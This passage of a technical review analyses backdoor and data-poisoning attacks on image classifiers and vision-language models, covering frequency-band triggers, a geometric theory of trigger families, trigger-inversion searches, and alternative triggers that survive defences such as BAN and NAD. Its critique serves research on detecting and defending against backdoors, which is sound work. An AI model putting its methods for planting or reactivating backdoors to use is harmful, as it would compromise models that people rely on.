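The claim also depends on what "distribution" means. In the mirror test by Li, Zhai and colleagues, the patch backdoors almost stopped working. Mirroring keeps the size of every DCT coefficient and reverses the sign of half of them. If the distribution consists of sizes, their networks had not learned it, or had learned it together with the patch's position. If it also includes the signs, it contains everything in the image, since the DCT loses no information, and memorising the distribution is the same as memorising the trigger. Rao and colleagues used other networks, whose backdoors might have kept working after mirroring, but they report no experiment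 that distinguishes between the two meanings.

### Which bands a model picks up

Papers on frequency-based attacks show that networks can learn triggers in many parts of the spectrum. In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 models with a middle-frequency trigger and a high-frequency trigger. The attack success rate was 99.90% for both. On traffic signs, it was 98.59% for the middle frequency and 99.12% for the high one. Networks therefore have no fixed preference that stops them from learning a trigger in either band. But because the models were trained separately, these results don't show whether a backdoor learned in one band also responds to triggers in the other.

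Hammoud and Ghanem (2022), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, mapped the sensitivity of clean networks by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, triggers in the most sensitive frequencies had an attack success rate of 72.31% with 0.2% of the data poisoned, and 99.44% with 1%. A test of backdoored models on new frequencies could use such a map as its clean-model control. Running the same procedure on a backdoored network, but counting target-class outputs instead of errors, would directly measure how far its response spreads from the trained frequency.

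Barni and colleagues changed the strength of their stripes between training and testing but kept the frequency at 6. They also trained a digit classifier with two triggers, each with its own target digit. One was a ramp that brightened steadily from left to right, and the other brightened to the middle and then darkened. Both consist mostly of very low frequencies, and their left halves are identical. The network usually told them apart, with some confusion when the ramp was present, so it had learned more than the trigger's frequency band. It had to learn this because the two triggers had different labels, and a network trained on the ramp alone might have responded to both.

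Feng and colleagues similarly observe that frequency-based attacks are generally tested with the trained trigger or with new triggers generated by the same rule.

### The nearest test so far

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that train a model on some frequencies and test it on others. The closest is *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026), a September preprint on models that describe images or answer questions about them. Its trigger mixes some of another image's amplitudes into the clean image and keeps the clean image's phases. Because the phases differ between images, so do the pixel changes. On Flickr8k, a standard captioning dataset, the ASR (here, the rate at which the attacker's text appears in the output) was 98.4% to 99.8% for three models. On a more varied dataset, it ranged from 54.5% to 89.3%. These models evidently did not need a fixed pixel pattern.

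Prodhan and colleagues then left each trained model unchanged and confined the trigger to a single frequency band. The last row below gives their measure of image quality as a typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Typical change in grey levels | 8.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

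They conclude that the backdoors respond mainly to low frequencies. The last row gives another explanation. Photographs have little content at middle and high frequencies, so mixing in the same share of another photograph's amplitudes changes the image much less at those frequencies than at low ones.

Their results on trigger strength suggest that this difference could produce the whole pattern. With 15% of the other image's amplitudes mixed in, the trigger changed pixels by about 10 grey levels and InstructBLIP's ASR was 84.4%. With 5%, the change was nearly 6 grey levels and ASR fell to 31.6%. At a change of 1.3 grey levels, an ASR near zero would be unsurprising in any frequency band. A fair comparison would require strengthening the middle- and high-frequency triggers until they changed the image as much as the low-frequency one.

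Blurring cut LLaVA's attack success rate on Flickr8k from 98.4% to 8.5%, while InstructBLIP's fell only to 75.9%. The LLaVA result fits poorly with a purely low-frequency backdoor, because blurring mostly removes high frequencies. LLaVA's backdoor may need content from several frequency bands at once, or the blur may have been strong enough to weaken the low band too.

Even with equal strengths, this would test which parts of a trained trigger are sufficient to activate the backdoor. It would show how a model responds to a frequency missing from its poisoned data only if the training trigger had left that band untouched.

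A true held-out test would also need a sensible measure of distance between frequencies. Consider stripes that repeat 6 and 7 times across 32 pixels. Their magnitude spectra do not overlap at all, so by that measure a trigger at frequency 7 is entirely new to a model trained at 6. But a small filter covers only a few pixels, and over that distance the two look much the same. For a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, the size of the response to a wave of strength $\Delta$ is

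$$2\Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi f}{m}\right)$$

This gives $1.11\Delta$ at frequency 6 and $1.27\Delta$ at frequency 7. Changing the frequency from 6 to 7 therefore has the same effect on that filter as making the old stripes 14% stronger, and the opacity experiments suggest that a backdoor would easily tolerate such a change. Success at frequency 7 would thus be weak evidence that the model had learned a rule about a band. The same problem would arise if the model were trained at frequencies 4, 6 and 8 and tested at 7.

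Holding out a wider range, such as all frequencies from 8 to 12, would be more informative, provided the new stripes were as easy to detect against natural images as the trained ones. The test should also include the trained stripes shifted sideways. If a model doesn't respond to the shifted stripes, it has learned the stripes' position as well as their frequency, and its response to a new frequency would be hard to interpret.

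## A geometric theory of trigger families and its test

Whether an unseen trigger is close to a trained one depends on how the network encodes both, as the stripes at frequencies 6 and 7 illustrate. Feng and colleagues build a theory on this idea in *Lilith*, a preprint of July 2026. They measure the distance between triggers in the network's representation and calculate the distance from the trained trigger within which an unseen one is certain to work. They then train networks on a single trigger, the anchor, and test them on families of triggers absent from the training data.

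The attacker in the experiments can alter a small share of the training data but doesn't know the victim network's architecture or control its training. The attacker instead works with a stand-in network and separate data, looking first for an anchor whose triggered images form a tight group well inside the target class, and then for limited variations on the anchor that the stand-in encodes in nearly the same place.

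### Centre, radius and reach

Each representation is a point in a space with many dimensions. The later layers turn that point into a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Adding one trigger $\theta$ to many images produces a cloud of points. The cloud's centre, $\mu(\theta)$, is the average of the points. Its radius, $r(\theta)$, is the smallest distance from the centre that takes in a share $1-\delta$ of them, for example 95% when $\delta$ is 0.05. The centre shift, $a(\theta)$, is the distance between the new trigger's centre and the anchor's centre, $\mu(\theta_A)$. The shift and the radius together give the reach:

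$$\rho(\theta) = a(\theta) + r(\theta)$$

At least 95% of the images with the new trigger lie within this distance of the anchor's centre. The margin is the target class's lead over its nearest rival at that centre, where $s_j$ is the score of class $j$:

$$\gamma = s_t(\mu(\theta_A)) - \max_{j \neq t} s_j(\mu(\theta_A))$$

Suppose that no class score can change by more than $L$ when the representation moves by one unit. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If the representation moves a distance $d$ from the anchor's centre, the target's score can fall by at most $Ld$ and a rival's can rise by at most $Ld$. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $2Ld$, and the target class still wins if $\gamma - 2Ld > 0$. Putting the reach in place of $d$ gives the condition for success:

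$$\rho(\theta) < \frac{\gamma}{2L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{ASR}(\theta) \geq 1-\delta$$

With a margin of 6 and $L = 1$, the limit is 3.

| Trigger | Centre shift | Radius | Reach | Guaranteed ASR ($\delta = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | At least 95% |
| Near variation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | At least 95% |
| Far variation | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | None |

Feng and colleagues calculate a lower bound on a whole family's ASR by averaging the guarantees for its triggers, counting a trigger without a guarantee as zero. If eight triggers in a family of ten are like the near variation and two are like the far one, the family's ASR is at least 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. The true figure could be close to 100% if the two far triggers also work.

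The argument comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that dividing a classifier's margin $\gamma$ by a Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. For straight-line distance, their limit is $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$. This looks larger than Feng and colleagues' limit because $L$ here bounds the change in all the scores together, while Feng and colleagues bound each score separately. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that bounds of this kind are the best possible if nothing is known about the network except its Lipschitz constant.

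### Why a trigger beyond the limit can still work

The limit allows for the worst direction in which a representation could move. For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the target class scores $z_1$ while its only rival scores $-z_1$. The target class wins wherever $z_1$ is positive. An anchor centred at (3, 0) has a margin of 6 and lies exactly 3 from the boundary.

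In the last row of the table, the centre moves by 2.0, so the reach is 3.2 whatever the direction. If the centre moves straight towards the boundary, to (1, 0), a cloud with a radius of 1.2 extends 0.2 units past the boundary, and some images may fail. If it moves parallel to the boundary, to (3, 2), the margin is still 6 and every image within the radius is at least 1.8 units from the boundary. Even a parallel shift of 20 would not weaken the backdoor.

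The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the region in which triggers work may extend much further in some directions than in others. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives some evidence that direction matters in real networks. It estimated the average direction in which a trained trigger moved the representation, and found that moving in this direction strongly raised the target class's score but hardly affected the other classes' scores. A new trigger that pushes images the same way could work even if it also moves them a long way in other directions.

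### From the trigger's settings to the victim network

The theory also covers changes to the trigger itself. A small change in its settings changes the image by a limited amount, and that moves the representation by a limited amount. Let $\eta$ be the largest allowed change in the settings and $C\eta$ the furthest that any image's representation can move as a result. The centre then moves by at most $C\eta$, and Feng and colleagues show that the radius grows by at most $2C\eta$. The reach of every such trigger is at most

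$$r(\theta_A) + 3C\eta$$

With an anchor radius of 1.2 and a limit of 3, all triggers with $C\eta$ below 0.6 are certain to work.

Feng and colleagues call this bound conservative, and a shorter argument improves it. At least 95% of the anchor's images start within 1.2 units of its centre, and each moves by at most $C\eta$ when the trigger changes, so they end up within $1.2 + C\eta$ of the centre. The guarantee therefore holds for any $C\eta$ below 1.8, which makes the guaranteed neighbourhood three times as wide without new assumptions.

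An attacker can calculate these distances only on the stand-in. To apply them to the victim, Feng and colleagues divide the reach by its limit, which gives 2.2/3, or 0.73, for the near variation. They assume that the victim's ratio exceeds the stand-in's by at most a fixed amount, $\kappa$. The near variation is certain to work on the victim if $\kappa$ is less than 0.27.

They vary the datasets, architectures and methods of choosing triggers, and take the attack's success as support for the assumption, but they don't measure $\kappa$. Triggers can succeed without meeting the condition, so ASR can be high even when $\kappa$ is large.

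The paper doesn't report any measured margins, radii or values of $L$ either, so its experiments test whether the attack works, not whether it stops working where the theory allows it to. Brau and colleagues explain why $L$ is hard to find for a whole network. It is unknown after ordinary training, and multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a value so large that the guarantee becomes tiny. But this theory needs $L$ only for the layers after the representation. If the representation comes from the last hidden layer, each score is a weighted sum of its coordinates, and $L$ is the length of the longest weight vector, which anyone with the trained network could calculate.

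Measurements from another experiment support the assumption that triggered images form a compact group. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports where clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images lie in the representation just before a network's classification layer. The ranges below cover the nine non-target classes.

| Measurement | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre to clean target centre | 5.1 to 6.2 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
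| Typical distance of an image from its class centre | 1.8 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

The trigger moved images from every class close to the target and packed them more tightly than before. These figures cover only the trained trigger. A full test of the theory would add the same measurements for unseen triggers, along with the margin and $L$, and compare the predicted limit with the distance at which ASR actually falls.

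### Results in 75 settings

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-1K. They attacked three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a version of VGG-13) and two vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, for a total of 75 combinations. For each rate, the table gives the extremes across the 25 combinations of dataset and model.

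| Poisoning rate | Lowest mean ASR, unseen triggers | Highest | Largest generalisation gap | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90.0% | 98.9% | 5.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 1% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 94.3% | 100.0% | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |

The transformers generally responded a little less than the convolutional networks, but none of the 75 results is a failure. In a few cases the unseen triggers did slightly better than the anchor. The loss of clean accuracy is noticeable in some settings, but far too small to explain these results.

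This is strong evidence against the exact-pattern hypothesis. Triggers chosen on one network also worked on others with different architectures and data, which suggests that the neighbourhood isn't peculiar to the network on which the attacker measured it. However, the published spreads describe only differences between triggers, not how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same network again.

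Feng and colleagues also compared *Lilith* with earlier attacks. They trained each earlier attack on its usual trigger and tested it on an equally wide family of unseen variations. Most earlier attacks lost more of their success than *Lilith* did. But Feng and colleagues chose *Lilith*'s variations for their position in the stand-in's representation and don't describe a similar selection for the other attacks. Part of *Lilith*'s advantage may come from choosing better test triggers rather than from planting a broader backdoor.

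### Which unseen triggers worked on CIFAR-10

One experiment separates these two sources of success. It uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, and draws the unseen triggers in several ways. Most of the draws stay within a subspace, changing the anchor only along a limited set of directions.

| Test triggers | Mean ASR | Spread between triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, used in training | 99.5% | Single trigger |
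| Family from a generator trained to match the anchor's representation | 97.1% | 1.7 points |
| Random draws in the subspace, screened by representation | 93.5% | 2.4 points |
| Evenly spread draws in the subspace (Sobol sampling) | 91.4% | 1.6 points |
| Random draws in the subspace, not screened | 75.0% | 9.9 points |
| Draws outside the subspace | 10.1% | 0.1 points |

Even without a generator, screening random draws by their representation on the stand-in raised ASR by 18.5 points over unscreened draws. Feng and colleagues conclude that a trigger's success depends on whether it matches the anchor's representation, regardless of how the attacker produced it.

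A typical unscreened draw worked on roughly 65% to 85% of the images, since the mean was 75% and the spread was 9.9 points. If three quarters of the draws had worked on every image and the rest on none, the mean would have been the same, but the spread would have been about 43 points. In the theory's terms, a typical random trigger pushes the edge of the cloud across the boundary while most of the cloud stays inside. The neighbourhood hypothesis predicts this kind of gradual weakening.

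The same figures suggest that the screen rejected most of the draws. A mean of 93.5% is about 1.9 standard deviations above the unscreened mean. If the draws are roughly normally distributed, even a perfect screen would have to reject about nine in ten of them to reach that mean. Feng and colleagues don't report how many they rejected. The 93.5% is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who can choose among many candidates, while 75.0% is closer to what an arbitrary trigger from the subspace would achieve.

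The Sobol result is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Sobol sampling spreads points more evenly than random sampling, but over the same region the two should give similar averages and similar spreads. Here the averages differ by 16.4 points, and the random draws have six times the spread. The table in *Lilith* lists bounded sampling but no screening for the Sobol triggers, although a sentence in the text could mean that Feng and colleagues screened them too. If they didn't, the Sobol triggers probably came from a different region, perhaps one closer to the anchor. In that case, staying close to the anchor would be enough for an ASR above 90%, and the screen would matter less than it seems.

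The triggers outside the subspace probably scored 10.1% because they had no effect and the test still included images from the target class. Triggers that scrambled the predictions would be unlikely to score so uniformly. Removing the target-class images would lower the score outside the subspace to about 0.1% and the score of the unscreened draws to about 72%. The other scores would change by a percentage point or less.

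It is unclear why these triggers failed so completely. In a separate test, family triggers kept working after Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and resizing, all of which would also change the image outside the chosen subspace, so small arbitrary changes evidently don't disable the backdoor. The failed triggers may therefore have been much further from the anchor than the successful ones. Feng and colleagues don't give the distances, so we can't tell from this result whether direction or distance caused the failure.

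### What training adds, and the missing clean model

The theory takes as given that training has produced a compact group of triggered images with a positive margin. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, model the training itself, for linear classifiers and data with two classes. They add a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to the poisoned examples and test with a trigger of fixed strength. With a squared-error loss, the weight that the classifier learns along the trigger's direction is approximately

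$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + D\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training. The weight rises with $\alpha$ to a peak at $\sqrt{B/D}$ and then declines. A faint trigger leaves little trace in the training data. A very strong one needs only a small weight to put the poisoned examples in the right class, so the classifier then responds weakly to a fainter copy.

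Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a four-pixel trigger in a corner. Their formula also helps explain the rule of thumb from the opacity experiments that a backdoor stops working at about half the trained strength. For strong training triggers, $h$ is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$, so the effect of a test trigger depends on the ratio of its strength to the trained strength. A classifier that fits its data closely scores clean images near −1 and fully triggered images near +1, so the score crosses zero at about half the trained strength.

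The linear model also makes it possible to calculate the effect of a trigger in a new direction. When the data vary equally in all directions, the learned weights are, on average, a mixture of the trained trigger's direction $v$ and the direction $\mu$ that points towards the target class's average. A new trigger with direction $u$ and strength $\beta$ changes the score by

$$\beta\,(a\,u\cdot\mu + b\,u\cdot v)$$

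where $a$ and $b$ are the two learned weights. If $u$ is at right angles to $\mu$ and 60 degrees away from $v$, it has half the effect of the trained trigger. But a new trigger can also succeed by pointing towards the target class, and then it needs no backdoor, because a clean classifier learns that direction too.

*Lilith* reports no ASR for its triggers on a clean model, so it can't separate these two routes. A second experiment in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, on CIFAR-10, confirms that this control matters more for computed triggers than for ordinary patches.

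| Trigger | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Computed to favour the target class | 74.8% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 0.5% | 99.9% |

The anchor in *Lilith* is closer to the first kind, because Feng and colleagues choose one that the stand-in places on the target's side of the boundary. If the stand-in has no backdoor, such an anchor is already an adversarial pattern for that network. They justify their assumption about transfer by citing research showing that adversarial patterns often fool several networks at once. That research is also a reason to expect some response from a clean victim.

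It is uncertain how large that response would be. The example triggers in *Lilith* change some pixels by about 27 grey levels out of 255, while the computed triggers in the table can change a pixel by at most 8. But the researchers computed the triggers in the table separately for each image, and a single pattern that has to work on every image is less likely to fool a clean network.

Poisoning clearly contributes something. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the mean ASR of the unseen triggers rises with the poisoning rate, from 92.8% at 0.5% poisoning to 97.1% at 1% and 100% at 5%. Testing an unpoisoned model would show how much of the 92.8% is due to the backdoor.

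### A wide neighbourhood around a chosen trigger

If *Lilith*'s unseen triggers do work through the backdoor, the results fit a network that responds to a wide neighbourhood around one anchor better than a network that has learned a rule. Every trigger in the family is a limited variation on that anchor, and the response is strongest for the variations chosen to resemble it most closely in the stand-in's representation. The only shared property of the triggers that the theory uses is their distance to the anchor's centre, so it would apply equally to a network that had learned a rule and to one that had placed its boundary some way from the anchor.

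As further evidence, Feng and colleagues plot the representation. Images with the anchor and images with the family triggers cluster in the same region near the target class. They made the plot with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together in two dimensions but distorts the distances between groups. The plot can therefore show that the triggers share a region, but not whether their reach is below the limit.

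The paper claims that a new trigger need not resemble the anchor in its pixels. This follows from the theory, because two different images can have almost the same representation. The experiments hardly test the claim, since every trigger in the family starts from the anchor and stays within a limit on visible change. A better test would use a trigger that looks nothing like the anchor but has nearly the same representation.

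The argument for a rule depends on the subspace. Anyone can check whether a trigger lies in it without running the network, and a rule such as "any change along these directions" would produce the contrast between 75.0% inside and no apparent response outside. The parallel shift in the two-coordinate example shows how a network could behave this way, with a working region that extends indefinitely along some directions and ends quickly along others. To distinguish the two explanations, one could test triggers at increasing distances from the anchor, in equal steps inside and outside the subspace. Under the neighbourhood hypothesis, both groups should become less effective with distance, perhaps at different rates. If the network follows a rule, triggers inside the subspace should keep working well beyond the distance at which those outside fail.

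The width of *Lilith*'s neighbourhood also depends partly on the attacker's choice of anchor. Feng and colleagues selected one that leaves as much room as possible around its triggered images, so an ordinary patch or stripe pattern may leave much less. Breadth can vary greatly among triggers that nobody selected for it, as it did between the RFC citation and the longer phrase in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

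## Searches of trained models for triggers nobody planted

The attacker in *Lilith* chose unseen triggers using a stand-in network, but anyone who has the trained model can search it directly for inputs that cause the same behaviour as the planted trigger. Defenders developed many of these searches to find backdoors without needing the poisoned data.

*BEAGLE* (2023) describes the usual method, trigger inversion. The search takes a few clean images and a suspected target class $t$, then adjusts a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ until the model assigns all the altered images to that class. In simplified form, it minimises

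$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ outputs $t$ for every image. The second penalises large triggers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. A defender repeats the search for each class and suspects a backdoor if one class needs only an unusually small trigger. The formula assumes a particular form of trigger, and *BEAGLE* reports that a search that works against one kind of attack may fail against another.

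The trigger here is universal, meaning that a single pattern has to work on all the images. Other searches compute a separate change for each image, which is much easier.

Some searches recover triggers similar to the planted one. *UNICORN* (2023) searched a model whose trigger was a yellow patch in the upper right corner and found a working yellow patch in the same corner with slightly different pixels. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, needed only one clean image to recover triggers that closely resembled the planted ones and worked nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet classifiers. Both results are consistent with a backdoor that responds to a range of triggers similar to the planted one. Two earlier studies, however, found working triggers that looked quite different from the planted ones.

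### A continuous set of working patches

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) backdoored a CIFAR-10 network by poisoning 1% of its training data with a three-by-three-pixel patch at random positions. They then repeated an inversion search from different random starting points, and it returned very different patches. These patches formed a continuous set, and many had a higher attack success rate than the planted one.

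Qiao and colleagues mapped the set of effective triggers by training small generator networks to produce patches that varied as much as possible while keeping the target class's probability above a threshold. Patches that met a high threshold mostly lay within the wider set that met a lower one. A response that weakens gradually would produce this nesting.

There are 512 ways to colour nine pixels black or white, or 51 if patterns that differ only by rotation, reflection or colour inversion count as one. The researchers planted each of the 51 in a separate model. The patches they generated for the target class had an average attack success rate above 94.3%, while patches from the same search for any other class stayed below 5.8%. The other classes are a useful control because the network, patch size and search are the same. They can't fully replace a clean model, because all 51 models had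 the same target class and a clean network might also be easier to push towards that class.

One of the planted patterns was a checkerboard. The model also responded to its inverse, with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. The inverse is as far from the original in pixel values as a black-and-white patch can be. But moving a checkerboard one pixel sideways also swaps its colours, so two of the inverse's three columns exactly match two columns of the original, one pixel over. The model had trained on the patch at random positions, and a filter that detected those two columns would respond to both patterns. Qiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it shows how a trigger can be far from the planted one in pixel values and still contain most of it.

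The recovered patches were not interchangeable, since the planted trigger sometimes still had an attack success rate of more than 51% after a model was retrained to ignore a single recovered patch. Retraining on patches from the generator reduced that rate to 5.9% or less with the best threshold.

### Patches found without the planted trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone with only the model and some test images could take control of it. They first made the classifier less sensitive to fine noise, then computed large changes that made it misclassify images. On poisoned classifiers, these changes often contained dense patches of colour, usually related to the colours of the planted trigger. A person chose a patch and either cropped it or made a solid square in its main colour. The researchers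 then placed the same crop or square on other images.

They tested three attack methods on classifiers with five ImageNet classes.

| Patch | BadNets | Hidden-trigger attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 72.6% | 74.6% | 59.0% |
| Patch chosen by a person | 89.2% | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| Patch from the method of Qiao and colleagues | 43.6% | 50.3% | 40.1% |
| Random crop from the altered images | 11.0% | 14.3% | 18.0% |

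The chosen patches were more effective than the planted trigger in all three cases, though the planted triggers were fairly weak. The 89.2% is also the result for the best of several patches made for that model. Random crops had little effect, so most of the altered image was useless as a trigger.

Sun and colleagues also tried the method on models with polygon triggers from TrojAI, the backdoor-detection competition. They sampled 20 poisoned models from each of four rounds and reached average success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% with square patches, so these models didn't require the planted outline. A response to the right colour would explain the results as well as a learned rule about polygons would. The averages also combine solid squares with cropped patches, and the cropped patches worked better in the two examples the paper compares.

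This study did include clean models. In a test with 15 volunteers, patches made by those using the full method worked 97% of the time on poisoned TrojAI classifiers and 6% on clean ones, which is strong evidence that these patches depended on the poisoning. However, patches sometimes affected clean models too. In two other examples, the researchers say only that clean TrojAI classifiers still got more than half of the patched images right. Any mistake counts as an error in that test, so the error rate can be much higher than the ASR for one target class.

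### The argument that alternatives must exist

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, makes the more general claim that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. According to its abstract, the paper proves this, but it offers an argument based on several assumptions and no formal theorem.

The paper defines a trigger as a limited change to an image that usually makes the model output the target class. It also assumes that small random changes rarely alter the output, whether or not the image carries the trigger. According to the paper, both conditions can hold because the trigger is a rare exception among small changes, most of which are harmless, and this is possible when images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a random change typically has only $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of its length along any one chosen direction.

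The argument then turns to the 512 numbers that represent an image just before the network's final layer. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ be the average representations of clean and triggered images. The backdoor direction is

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

The researchers expect the planted trigger to move the representations of most images far in this direction, which mainly raises the target class's score. Any other pixel change that moves the representation the same way should therefore also favour the target class. Because the network compresses its input, many different pixel changes can produce the same movement.

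Near any given image, a network that turns 3,072 pixel values into a 512-number representation behaves almost like a linear map. A linear map between those sizes has at least 2,560 independent directions in which the pixels can change without affecting the representation. Adding a small change in one of these directions to the planted trigger gives a different trigger with the same effect.

But the same count applies to a clean network. If some change makes a clean network classify a cat as an airplane, thousands of equivalent changes also exist. The assumption about random changes also makes the existence of alternative triggers almost trivial, because the planted trigger plus a little noise already counts as one under the paper's definition. The argument doesn't establish the abstract's stronger claim that the alternatives are "perceptually distinct" from the planted trigger.

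The paper also defines the backdoor region inconsistently, first as part of the set of representations that the model assigns to the target class and later as the entire set. Under the later definition, the region includes every correctly classified image of the target class and every ordinary adversarial example that the model assigns to that class.

### Alternatives that survive a defence

The researchers searched for alternative triggers by changing each image separately, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. Their guided search looked for changes that favoured the target class and moved the representation along $d$. They tested four kinds of backdoor on three datasets and two network designs. With a limit of 32 grey levels out of 255, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18. The lowest of the 24 results was 63%, for image-specific triggers on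 TinyImageNet.

They then applied two published defences to backdoored CIFAR-10 models and searched again. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match the internal activity of a clean model.

| Planted backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
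| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Image-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

In most cases, the defences reduced the planted triggers' success rate to chance or close to it, while the search still succeeded on most images. The paper's introduction reports success rates above 90% after defences, but none of these eight results is that high. The researchers also retrained models on correctly labelled images that contained the planted trigger. This disabled most of the planted triggers, but many alternative triggers still worked.

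A defender who tests only the planted trigger would therefore overestimate how safe the repaired model is. It is less clear whether the alternative triggers work through what remains of the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) makes a similar claim about defended models, but its search starts with the planted trigger and alters it until it works again. A trigger found this way is more closely tied to the old backdoor than one found by starting from a clean image.

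### What a clean model would do

A search can also find ordinary adversarial examples, so the clean model needs the same search, with the same limit $\varepsilon$ on the change. The effect of poisoning is then the difference:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon)$$

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* doesn't report how clean models respond to a search for triggers. Its clean models received only the planted triggers, which had no more effect than chance. This shows only that the clean models had no backdoor for those triggers.

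Clean models could respond strongly to triggers nobody planted. The positive triggers described earlier often fooled a clean classifier, even though the researchers had computed them on a different network. Finding a trigger that fools a classifier is easier when the search runs on that classifier.

Several of the paper's results suggest that ordinary vulnerability to adversarial perturbations accounts for much of the effect. A plain search that aimed only at the target class and ignored $d$ did as well as the guided search or slightly better in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 with a limit of 32 grey levels. Stronger backdoors also did not make the search easier. The planted warping trigger worked on only 60% of CIFAR-10 images, but the plain search succeeded on 99% with a limit of 8 grey levels. The planted image-specific triggers worked on 88%, but the search succeeded on only 22%.

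The image-specific backdoor also gave strange results after the defences. If the tests of the defended models used the appendix's default limit of 8 grey levels, success rose from 22% with the plain search before the defences to 74% and 85% with the guided search afterwards. A defence that disabled the planted trigger is unlikely to have strengthened the backdoor, but retraining may have made the model easier to fool in general. The guided search also ran for ten times as many steps, which could explain part of the rise.

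The researchers argue that moving along $d$ distinguishes use of the backdoor from an ordinary adversarial shortcut. To check this, they moved the representations of 100 clean images along $d$, which raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. But moving an image's representation towards genuine members of the target class should have a similar effect in any classifier.

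The two directions may be almost the same. In the measurements from *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, triggered class centres were at most 1.8 units from the target's centre and clean ones at least 5.1. The angle between the trigger's direction and the direction towards real target images is then at most

$$\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1.8}{5.1}\right) \approx 21^\circ$$

If the networks in the 2026 paper are similar, an ordinary adversarial example aimed at the target class will also move largely along $d$.

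Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found stronger evidence that the backdoor has its own direction. They removed this direction from the weights of 33 backdoored transformers. The planted trigger's average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Clean accuracy should have fallen more if the models had needed the direction to recognise real members of the target class. Searching such a model for alternative triggers would be a good test. Triggers that depended on the backdoor should stop working, while ordinary adversarial examples should still work.

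Two related papers, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), compared backdoored and clean models under the same untargeted attack, which pushes an image out of its class without choosing another. On backdoored models, the altered images usually ended up in the target class and had internal features similar to those of triggered images. Planting a backdoor had changed which classes the models assigned to adversarial examples.

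The 2026 paper reports the opposite for its own untargeted attacks, in which the target class was among the least common results. The model with the warping backdoor assigned only 1% of the altered images to that class. The researchers explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary, which for most images isn't the boundary of the backdoor region. This may depend on the model. Qiao and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the one in the 2026 paper managed only 79%, so more of its images probably lie near an ordinary boundary. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the disagreement.

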